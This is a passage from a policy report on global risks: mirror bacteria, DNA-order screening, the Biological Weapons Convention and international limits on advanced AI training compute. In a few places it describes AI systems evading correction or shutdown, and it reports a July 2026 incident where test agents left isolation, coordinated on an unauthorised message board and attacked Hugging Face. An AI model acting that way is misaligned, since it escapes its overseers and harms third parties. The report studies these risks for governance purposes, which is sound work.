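That conclusion depends on how many natural bacteria predators kill. Suppose that for every 100 bacteria in a pond, predators kill 40 a day, other causes kill 10, and 50 new ones replace them. If mirror bacteria multiply at two-fifths of the natural rate, every 100 produce 20 new ones a day and lose only the 10 killed by other causes, so their numbers grow. If predators kill only 5 in every 100, natural bacteria produce 15 new ones a day. Mirror bacteria would then produce 6, fewer than the 10 that die, and would die out. In the preprint's own models, mirror bacteria can also invade once deaths from predators are included.

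Other critics think the immune system would cope better with mirror bacteria than the warning implies. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* points out that some defences attack microbes of either handedness. Natural bacteria survive these attacks by using proteins that fit those of their host, and a mirror bacterium's proteins would not fit. Cooper and Sweere accept that a few of these defences would still work, but doubt the body would activate them strongly enough.

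Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, note that some natural bacteria have mirror amino acids in their outer coats and that people can make antibodies against them. They also speculate, without evidence, that mirror microbes may already live unnoticed on Earth, in which case other life may be able to cope with them. They still conclude that the risks of building mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

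Ting Zhu, whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror molecules, is the best-known critic of the proposed restrictions. He told MIT Technology Review that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science" (*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Zhu (2025) objects to the sudden move from discussing mirror life to demanding hard limits on basic research. His objection is stronger against a ban on work with single molecules than against a ban on making whole organisms, which would block little research if nobody can build them anyway.

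### Why restraint is easier now

Scientists could probably build a mirror organism in 10 to 30 years, according to RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026), though AI might shorten that time. The European Union, the United States and China have all funded work towards mirror life, some of it as recently as 2019, but no group is known to be working on it now (Ireland, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, 2026). A ban would not require any company, army or university department to give up anything it already has.

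Mirror bacteria would also bring little benefit. They might be used to make long-lasting mirror-image medicines, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, points out that chemists can already make mirror molecules without them. A government that believes the warning about mirror bacteria gains almost nothing by cheating, even if others cheat, unlike the two countries on the Great Lakes.

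Creating mirror bacteria would be expensive for now, so few organisations could attempt it. The main public funders in the United States, Europe, China and Japan might be able to prevent it by refusing to pay. That would not be enough once the work became cheap, and in March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that further progress could widen the range of people able to try. Others could also copy the method after one laboratory had succeeded. Engineers could make the first mirror bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, but Adamala and colleagues warn that removing this safeguard would be fairly easy compared with building the organism.

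Several steps towards a halt have followed the warning. Some American funders have said they will not pay for work to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. In February 2026 the WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* urged governments to act before the technology exists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly declared that nobody should ever create mirror life. The Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*, which is drafting recommendations for governments, has co-chairs from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China. None of these steps binds a state.

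It is harder to decide how early to stop research toward mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues would stop research before anyone makes a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, but would allow most work on mirror molecules. The WHO reports that some scientists would forbid mirror ribosomes, which assemble proteins in cells. That rule would hold back Zhu's field more. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) covers a Geneva panel where Gérard Escher, an adviser to the host foundation, preferred a few clear, narrow prohibitions to a sweeping global framework. Narrow prohibitions would be easier to agree on, but they would let lawful research get closer to creating mirror bacteria.

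### Who checks DNA orders

Researchers have rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered from a supplier. To stop anyone from doing the same with a more dangerous virus, suppliers that screen orders compare each one with the genes of known pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping.

Most laboratories buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. The largest include Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies in the United States, Eurofins in Europe, and GenScript and BGI, which manufacture mainly in China. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to screen orders. The consortium estimates that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

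Governments mostly encourage screening without requiring it. A 2024 American framework required scientists with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered officials to revise it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. British guidance from October 2024 is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member governments must approve them. Most other countries have no specific rule.

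DNA suppliers and the heads of major AI companies signed an open letter asking the US Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for DNA orders, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter in which biosecurity organisations report their work. Suppliers that screen have a commercial reason to want such a law, because they have to pay staff to review suspicious orders and sometimes lose a sale, while rivals that do not screen can charge less.

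If suppliers with 80 per cent of the market screen their DNA orders, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would face a check four times out of five, but a determined attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen. Screening still catches careless attackers, and a refused order may alert the police. Some laboratories own machines that make DNA on site, so the rules also have to cover the makers of those machines.

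A few large markets could extend DNA screening well beyond their borders. Suppose a supplier in a country without screening rules makes 60 per cent of its sales to the United States and Europe, and screening costs 2 per cent of sales. If American and European buyers may use only companies that screen every order, the supplier will screen all its orders rather than lose those buyers, which also protects countries without such a rule. But if the rule covers only orders shipped to those two markets, the supplier will keep shipping the other 40 per cent without checks.

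A rule that covers a company's entire business therefore works much like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. It does not affect a company that sells only at home or to other countries without rules, and only the governments of those countries could make such a company screen. The smallest group that would suffice is the states that have DNA suppliers or makers of DNA machines. There are far fewer than 190 of them, but the group grows whenever a company opens in a new country. A common standard for checking customers, which two organisations are writing with support from the charitable fund Sentinel Bio, could make it easier for one government to rely on another country's checks.

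### A ban without inspectors

Screening does little to stop a government that can make its own DNA. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its nearly 190 member states to make or keep biological weapons. Israel has never signed it, and Egypt signed but has not ratified it.

The Biological Weapons Convention has a tiny secretariat and no inspectors. Members are supposed to report on their laboratories every year, but many don't. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but any permanent member can veto an investigation. In 2022 Russia asked the Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine, and the Council rejected the request.

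The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the military's role until 1992. The American government believes that Russia and North Korea still have biological weapons programmes, which both deny.

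Inspectors would have a harder job than those who counted missiles under New START, because vaccine factories use much of the equipment that a weapons programme needs and a dangerous stock could fit in a freezer. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. Such a system would still need records or samples, which a cheating state could withhold.

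The strongest restraint on a state is probably that a contagious weapon could infect its own people. Leigh cites work by Jaime Yassif and colleagues, who argue that controls on equipment and knowledge matter most for terrorists, but that incentives matter as much as controls for governments, because a state with money, trained staff and secrecy can often get round the controls. They want governments to expect serious consequences if caught. Mirror bacteria would be an even worse weapon, since no state could protect its own farms and forests from them. But the convention is about weapons, so a laboratory that built a mirror bacterium out of curiosity would probably not break it.

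### What a country can do for itself

Clean indoor air is a promising national hedge because it works against many airborne germs, including unidentified ones. Buildings can filter their air or bring in more from outside. Engineers are also testing far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that kills germs and seems to do little harm to people, and glycol vapours, which inactivate germs.

Suppose each infected person infects three others, all indoors, and air-cleaning equipment prevents 70 per cent of infections in any building where a country installs it. If every building has it, each infected person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak dies out. If homes don't have it and would account for half of infections without any equipment, each infected person infects 1.95 others. The outbreak then grows more slowly, and people also need masks or vaccines to stop it.

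Protective equipment can keep essential services running. If reusable respirators cost $40 apiece, a country could buy them for 10 million workers in power, water, food and health care for $400 million. The workers would also need training and spare filters, and their families would need protection at home.

Vaccines take longer. After Covid-19, an international campaign set out to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new virus. If cases doubled every three days, one case would become about 10 billion in that time, more than the number of people alive. If clean air and masks slowed the doubling to every ten days, one case would become about 1,000. A vaccine developed in 100 days would therefore mainly help countries that can slow the outbreak first, and poorer countries would probably have neither the equipment to do this nor early doses.

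These hedges could save many lives in an outbreak of an engineered virus that spread mainly through the air and between people. They would do much less against mirror bacteria, which could live in soil and water and infect crops and livestock. Cooper and Sweere think that a few existing antibiotics would work and that scientists could develop some vaccines, though not of the mRNA type. But antibiotics normally rely on the immune system to finish clearing an infection, and the immune system might not respond to mirror bacteria. The WHO thinks it would probably be impossible to protect every affected species and the environment.

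A rich country might shelter some of its people in filtered buildings and feed them from factories like those proposed for producing food if sunlight were blocked. But it could not clear mirror bacteria from its fields or rivers once they had settled there. Even an island free of the bacteria would remain at risk, because birds or ocean currents could carry them there even if it quarantined travellers.

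## Advanced AI: who would have to agree to hold back

A dangerously capable AI system could harm people in every country, wherever it was trained. It might pursue its own aims and evade attempts to correct it or shut it down, which researchers call loss of control. Or it might make mass harm easy for its users, for instance by helping a small group design a pathogen or attack a power grid. Border controls would not keep it out, because it could act through the internet and anyone with its files could copy it.

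An advanced AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions that engineers write line by line. Training is an automated process that adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, known as weights, until the system does well at its tasks. Nobody can yet tell from the weights how the system will behave in a new situation. Experts disagree about how great the danger is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose leaders are far more pessimistic than the surveyed researchers as a whole.

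If one dangerous AI system is enough for a catastrophe, prevention follows the weakest-link rule, but only among states where somebody could build such a system. Those states are the smallest group whose agreement to hold back would be enough. The size of the group depends mostly on how much equipment it takes to build a dangerous system and who has that equipment.

### Where the chips are

Developers train the leading systems on tens of thousands of specialised chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 25,000, and cites estimates that a system in 2030 could take millions.

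Few companies can make these chips. Scher and colleagues report that the American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of them and that TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Two or three firms, mainly South Korean, make most of the fast memory the chips need. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

China has its own chip industry, and a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how far it has got. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that about 113,000 Huawei chips are running there, equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units in satellite photographs and estimated how much heat they could remove, and from that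 how much power the computers could use. Coloured smears in one image showed that fans were turning. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The world's largest AI data centre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye put Horinger at about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated two weeks later, puts the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about 18 times Horinger's total. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 by early 2028, less than a tenth of what Colossus 2 has now.

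American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China, explain much of the gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and doubt that it will catch up by 2030. Huawei's main shortage at present is memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable fast memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

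The United States could itself narrow the gap by selling China more chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips sold to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

Countries outside China can't buy many Chinese chips either. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. So for now, the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together decide which countries outside China get large numbers of advanced chips, though they might also need Japan, which makes other essential equipment. Including China, that makes five or six governments.

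Smuggling weakens their control. *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Huang now believes smugglers are trading computers that contain Nvidia chips. The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total, because ten thousand would be less than 1 per cent of Colossus 2 but could be enough for one large training run.

### A treaty with two powers at the centre

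Scher and colleagues have written a complete draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would stay in force, possibly for decades, until researchers had solved the problem of controlling such AI.

The draft limits training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need none. Many existing systems were trained with more than the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Companies could keep running those systems but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ calculations. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a system can do, but nobody can reliably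 predict that before training it, and calculations are fairly easy to count.

To enforce the limit, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a declared data centre where inspectors could check how they are used. Officials would also track every new chip from the factory. The table shows how long groups of different sizes would take to do 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ calculations, assuming, as Scher and colleagues do, that the chips use low-precision arithmetic and work at half their top speed. The second column gives their judgement of how easily governments could find each group.

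| H100-equivalents | Finding them | Time for 10²⁴ calculations | Time for 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | difficult | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | probably difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | easy | 3 hours | 12 days |

A data centre like Horinger could pass the upper limit in an afternoon, so a government that expelled its inspectors could break the treaty before other governments met to discuss it. One run just over the limit would probably not produce superintelligence, but months of larger runs might. Scher and colleagues accept this short warning because they want people to keep the benefits of existing systems. If governments scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild both.

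A limit on calculations is not enough if researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer, so the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. The ban would be hard to enforce, but Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and other countries would offer asylum to those who reported cheating.

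The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that runs the treaty. The council would act only by consensus, so each could block the other. Both would receive all the information inspectors collected. Other powerful states might join the council later. Taiwan could declare itself bound without signing, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

States that stayed out of the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines to make them, a penalty much like the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. They could still rent computing power from data centres in member states, where inspectors would watch its use. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its equipment. Before leaving, a member would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large groups of chips.

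Scher and colleagues argue that the halt must cover every country. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, someone else would catch up in a couple of years.

### What makes the group larger

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett also helped write the draft treaty and agrees with its account of the danger, but much of the analysis applies to milder rules too, since a government can't enforce a safety standard on training runs it can't find.

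Training a leading system may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. If a dangerous system existed, governments would therefore have to watch small groups of chips everywhere. Its makers also could not prove they had deleted it, because training leaves copies on many machines and one could have leaked.

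For this reason the draft treaty concentrates on training and lets people run existing systems. This choice relied on a judgement from August 2025 that no existing system could do much to advance AI research by itself. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research. A treaty signed today might also have to control how companies use some existing systems, which would require more inspectors in more places.

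Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. If a dangerous system needs 10²⁶ calculations today, it would need 10²⁴ after 4.2 years at the low rate, or after about thirteen months at the high rate. In the table, 10,000 chips would take four months to train it today, and governments could probably find that many. After the hundredfold fall, 100 chips could do it in the same time, and governments would probably struggle to find them.

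A fall in the computing power needed to build a dangerous AI system can greatly increase the number of states that have to hold back. Suppose two states have a million chips each, five more have 100,000, twenty more have 10,000 and sixty more have 1,000. If building the system takes 100,000 chips running for a month, seven states could do it. If the requirement falls to 1,000 chips for a month, 87 could, and a treaty among the original seven would leave out the other 80.

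The stocks of chips are growing too. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country's stock grew that fast while the compute needed fell threefold a year, its share of the compute it needed would rise about tenfold each year. A country that started with a thousandth of what it needed would have enough in about three years, or in about 16 months if the requirement fell sixtyfold a year.

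These dates are very uncertain. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. A halt would also slow the search for better methods, since companies test many of their ideas on large clusters, but researchers could still develop ideas on a few chips.

People who can't train an AI system can often download one. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can run or modify them. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models available to the public. They are further behind the most advanced systems, because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released.

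If a closed model sold to the public could help someone make a pathogen, an open-weight model might do the same within months. A few governments could prevent that, because a small number of companies, mostly Chinese and American, publish the strongest open-weight models. But the governments would have to act before publication, since nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

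Developers could also get around the limit with distributed training, in which many small groups of chips work on one system over ordinary connections. If this became practical for dangerous systems, no single site would need to be large enough to attract attention. Leading companies still publish research on making distributed training efficient. The draft treaty would ban that research, and Barnett also suggests capping the memory allowed in unmonitored clusters.

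### Two governments or all of them

Supporters of a two-power deal can point to the concentration of chips and companies. For the next year or two, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover most of the developers able to train a leading system, and the two governments could press their allies to restrain the rest. They could also check on each other with their own satellites and spies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Barnett thinks a regime could plausibly start this way, but that it would weaken if more countries became able to build advanced AI or if fewer followed either power. A war between the United States and China would end even basic talks.

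In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a wider group, China and the members of NATO, with some weaker states outside. One of those outsiders might buy enough chips to match the signatories. The fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months, so Finke would let a signatory leave at four months' notice to stay ahead of such a state. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice because they fear that one departure would start a race. A short notice period probably makes the treaty easier to sign, but it also gives each member more reason to suspect that others are preparing to leave.

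Others argue that only universal rules would be legitimate, because everyone bears the risk. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could amend the main text without any other member's consent, and could support an attack on a country that had never signed. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) observes that India and many countries in the Global South judge AI rules by who gets access to the best models. To them, a ban by the two countries that already have those models could look like a way to keep their lead.

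Universal rules could also last longer. If dozens of countries will be able to build dangerous systems within a few years, they would be easier to persuade now, while most of them, as with mirror bacteria, would give up nothing they already have. A government with a working AI programme would demand much more in return for joining.

Critics usually object that universal negotiations are slow and tend to produce weak promises, as happened with the Paris Agreement. A treaty can instead start with a few countries and add others later. Scher and colleagues sketch stages in which the United States and China first make joint declarations, then tell each other about large training runs, and only later lead negotiations on limits and bring in other countries. The two may never give the others a real vote, so early members could ask for a fixed date by which the council must expand.

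Based on the evidence about chips, a two-power agreement would probably be enough to stop the largest training runs for a year or two, but it would not be enough for the decades the draft treaty is meant to last.

### Whether anyone could check

Some sceptics think a ban would not work however many states signed it, because nobody could verify it. The Horinger study partly supports this view. Analysts outside China found the data centres and judged which were working, but their estimate of the computing power ranged from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. They also could not tell whether the chips were training new systems or running existing ones.

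Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more by measuring its power use or rerunning a sample of the declared work. They could also slow the connections between chips, which would hinder training more than running a finished system, because training needs much faster connections. Military sites would be the hardest to inspect, since governments may refuse to open them. The draft treaty allows up to 20 inspections a year of suspected sites in each country, with access within 24 hours. Chips that can report reliably on their own use would make inspections less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take two to five years to develop.

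If governments did not trust these methods, they could switch the chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it. Barnett treats this as a last resort because everyone would lose the use of existing systems. But a shutdown would be much easier to verify, which counters the claim that a ban on large training runs is impossible to check.

The sceptics have a stronger case on research, because a few people with ordinary computers could work on a new method without using much power or buying anything unusual. Interviews and informers might catch a large secret programme, but would probably miss a small one. Nobody has a way to check that a model's weights have been deleted. Checking is therefore most reliable while dangerous systems still need large sites, which is also roughly when only a few states would have to sign a ban.

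### Free riding or mistrust

A government that refuses to hold back may be free riding, as on the Great Lakes, because it wants to gain at the others' expense. Or it may only fear that the others will cheat, as in the smallpox problem, where each country prefers to do its part as long as the others do too.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) argues that AI development is like the Great Lakes case if the payoffs meet certain conditions. It also notes that the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed arms races in both forms. He called the second a stag hunt, after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them can leave and catch a hare.

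Which form applies depends largely on how dangerous governments think the technology is. Suppose two states could build superintelligence. If only one does and all goes well, it gains 10 and the other loses 10. If both do and all goes well, neither gains on the other. The chance of a catastrophe, in which each loses 100, is the same whether one or both build it. The table shows one state's average score.

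| What the two states do | 5% chance of catastrophe | 10% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival holds back | 4.5 | −1 | −12 |
| It holds back, its rival builds | −14.5 | −19 | −28 |
| Both build | −5 | −10 | −20 |

At 5 per cent, each state does better by building whether or not its rival does, so both build and score −5, when both could have scored 0 by holding back. At 10 per cent, each does best by matching its rival. But being left behind is so damaging that a state should hold back only if it is more than 90 per cent sure its rival will too. At 20 per cent, it needs to be only 40 per cent sure.

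If p is the chance of catastrophe, the confidence a state needs before it will hold back is 10(1 − p) ÷ 100p. When p is below about 9 per cent, this exceeds 1, so no amount of inspection would persuade a state to hold back. Persuading governments that the danger is real and improving inspections therefore support each other. Above 9 per cent, governments that think catastrophe is more likely can accept weaker inspections. If a race also made developers careless and so raised the chance of catastrophe, states would need less confidence than the formula gives.

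Some of the competition seems to come from mistrust. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk, whose companies are among the leading developers, has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him. They also judged in mid-2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt, which would put both governments in the first column of the example.

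On the Great Lakes, each country could punish the other's cheating by polluting again. Dasdan notes that repeated dealings can sustain cooperation when the parties are patient and can detect and punish cheating. That may fail with AI if the first state to succeed gains such a large advantage, or causes so much harm, that nobody can punish it afterwards. An AI treaty therefore depends on catching a cheating state before it succeeds. Dasdan compares AI with earlier arms control agreements on eight points and finds the conditions for AI worse on most of them.

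### Where the talks stand

No government has proposed anything like the draft treaty, but the United States and China have started talking about AI. In May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep terrorists from getting the most advanced models, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy reports. In September they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

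Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Neither gave details. According to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

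Governments agree more on which systems deserve attention. South Korean and Chinese frameworks single out systems trained with about 10²⁶ calculations, and a draft bill in the US Congress would set a similar threshold. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, proposes an international reference point of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, which governments would review as methods improve. That is at least a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, and it would trigger closer scrutiny rather than a ban. A US executive order of June 2026 sets up only voluntary testing, with up to 30 days' government access to a model before its release, and rejects compulsory licences.

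In Paris on 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Company signatures may matter more here than in most treaties, since OpenAI and Anthropic train some of the most capable systems. But a company can abandon a voluntary promise when a rival gets ahead, and the US government, which has authority over both companies, made no promises in the Call.

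On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on all countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Such a framework could give a vote to the countries that a two-power treaty would leave out and bring them in before they have many chips. It could not limit the largest training runs unless Washington and Beijing agreed. If Barnett's estimates hold, the compute needed for a given level of ability will fall to between a third and a sixtieth of what it is now by Guterres's one-year deadline.

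## Advanced AI: what a few states could do without a universal agreement

A worldwide agreement on advanced AI may come too late or never, so some researchers have asked what one state or a small group could do without it. A state could pay for safety research and give away the results, or try to build the strongest systems before anyone less careful does. It could also threaten to sabotage a rival's dangerous project, or make its own society harder to damage. How well any of these works depends on what developers outside any agreement do.

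### Giving away safety research

Safety researchers look for ways to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers intended, and to notice and stop it when it doesn't. A method that worked would be a best-shot good, because one laboratory could find it and everyone could use it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) classes breakthroughs of this kind as best-shot goods, for example a way to prove mathematically that a system will behave as specified. It classes basic monitoring as a weakest-link good, because monitoring has to exist wherever anyone develops or uses AI. It also argues that common testing standards need broad participation, or companies will move to countries with looser rules.

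Companies underinvest in safety because they bear the cost while everyone shares the benefit. A large state has more reason to invest because it receives more of that benefit. If a catastrophe would cost the United States a year of output, about $30 trillion, then research that lowered its probability by one percentage point would be worth $300 billion to the United States alone. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers could act as one of Olson's privileged groups, for instance by enforcing safety standards that mainly serve their own interests but also protect others. They add that great powers acting separately may also provoke one another into racing, which would undo part of the gain.

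Finding a safer method does not ensure that developers will use it. If ten developers each had a 2 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 18 per cent a year. A method that cut each developer's chance to 0.2 per cent would reduce the combined risk to 2 per cent if all ten used it. If one refused, the combined risk would be 3.8 per cent, and more than half of that would come from the developer that refused.

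Whether a developer refuses a safety method depends a good deal on how it affects the product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a system on people's ratings of its answers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a safety technique that also improved performance. Companies adopted it without any treaty because it improved their products. A method that only made systems slower or more expensive would appeal least to the companies that were behind.

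The safety techniques that spread most easily may therefore also speed up the race. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". For example, better tools for seeing how a model works could help its overseers and also help someone build a more dangerous model. A leading state may then keep its safety research secret, and companies may present ordinary progress as safety work.

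The usual reply is to share the parts that reveal little. Blomquist and colleagues list tests, monitoring tools, shutdown mechanisms and procedures for handling incidents. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s when it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both governments wanted to avoid an accidental war, and according to Bucknall and colleagues the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Bucknall's team thinks research on verification and shared protocols would be suitable for cooperation between rivals today.

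Sharing safety research helps least where the danger is greatest. Blomquist and colleagues count research on alignment, or getting a system to pursue the intended aims, among the work most closely tied to capability. Sharing it could therefore also help other states build more capable systems. A shutdown mechanism is easy to share, but it may not stop a system that is smarter than its operators and acts to keep itself running.

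### A careful leader

Supporters of seeking a lead in AI argue that somebody will build very powerful AI, so a careful state or alliance should do it first. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed in the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that a coalition of democracies should secure the supply of chips, move ahead of its adversaries and offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that a comfortable American lead would leave room to slow down and get safety right. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, argues that faster development could even make relations between the powers more stable.

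The leader could use its AI systems to find and fix software flaws, design vaccines or watch for dangerous projects elsewhere. Amodei has written that a temporary lead could become a lasting one, because AI can help to build better AI.

The length of a state's lead in AI limits how much time it can spend on safety before a rival catches up. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), put China about six months behind the United States at the time. If making a system safe took two years, the United States would lose that lead a quarter of the way through. They also thought that China could very probably steal an American model's files if it wanted to, which would end the lead at once.

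A state that succeeds in building superintelligence safely has not yet protected anyone from other states that build it. If a careful state has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by building superintelligence and a careless rival has a 20 per cent chance, the careful state's success does not by itself remove the risk from the rival.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Only the careless rival builds it | 20% |
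| The careful state builds it first and stops the rival | 5% |
| The careful state builds it first and the rival builds it too | 24% |

If the careful state can't stop its rival, or find a defence that works against the rival's system, its own system has only added to the risk. A lead protects the world if the leader prevents every other dangerous project, by persuasion, purchase or force.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers of racing to build superintelligence. First, the United States might be overtaken. Second, the race might cause a war. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, and both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. War could also start if a state feared that its rival's AI would soon find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James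 Fearon thinks countermeasures could prevent even a superintelligence from doing this, but a frightened government might attack before finding out whether they work. Third, hurried developers might lose control of what they build.

Developers in the leading country have already had such lapses on a small scale. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

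Another objection is that a state able to stop every other project could probably dictate to other governments on much else, and might escape control by its own citizens. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* reports a warning that a race would weaken liberal democracy and make a great-power war more likely. Supporters answer that a democracy with courts and elections would hold such power more safely than a dictatorship, and that it can promise to share the benefits. Rival governments have little reason to rely on that promise, since nobody could enforce it once the leading state had won.

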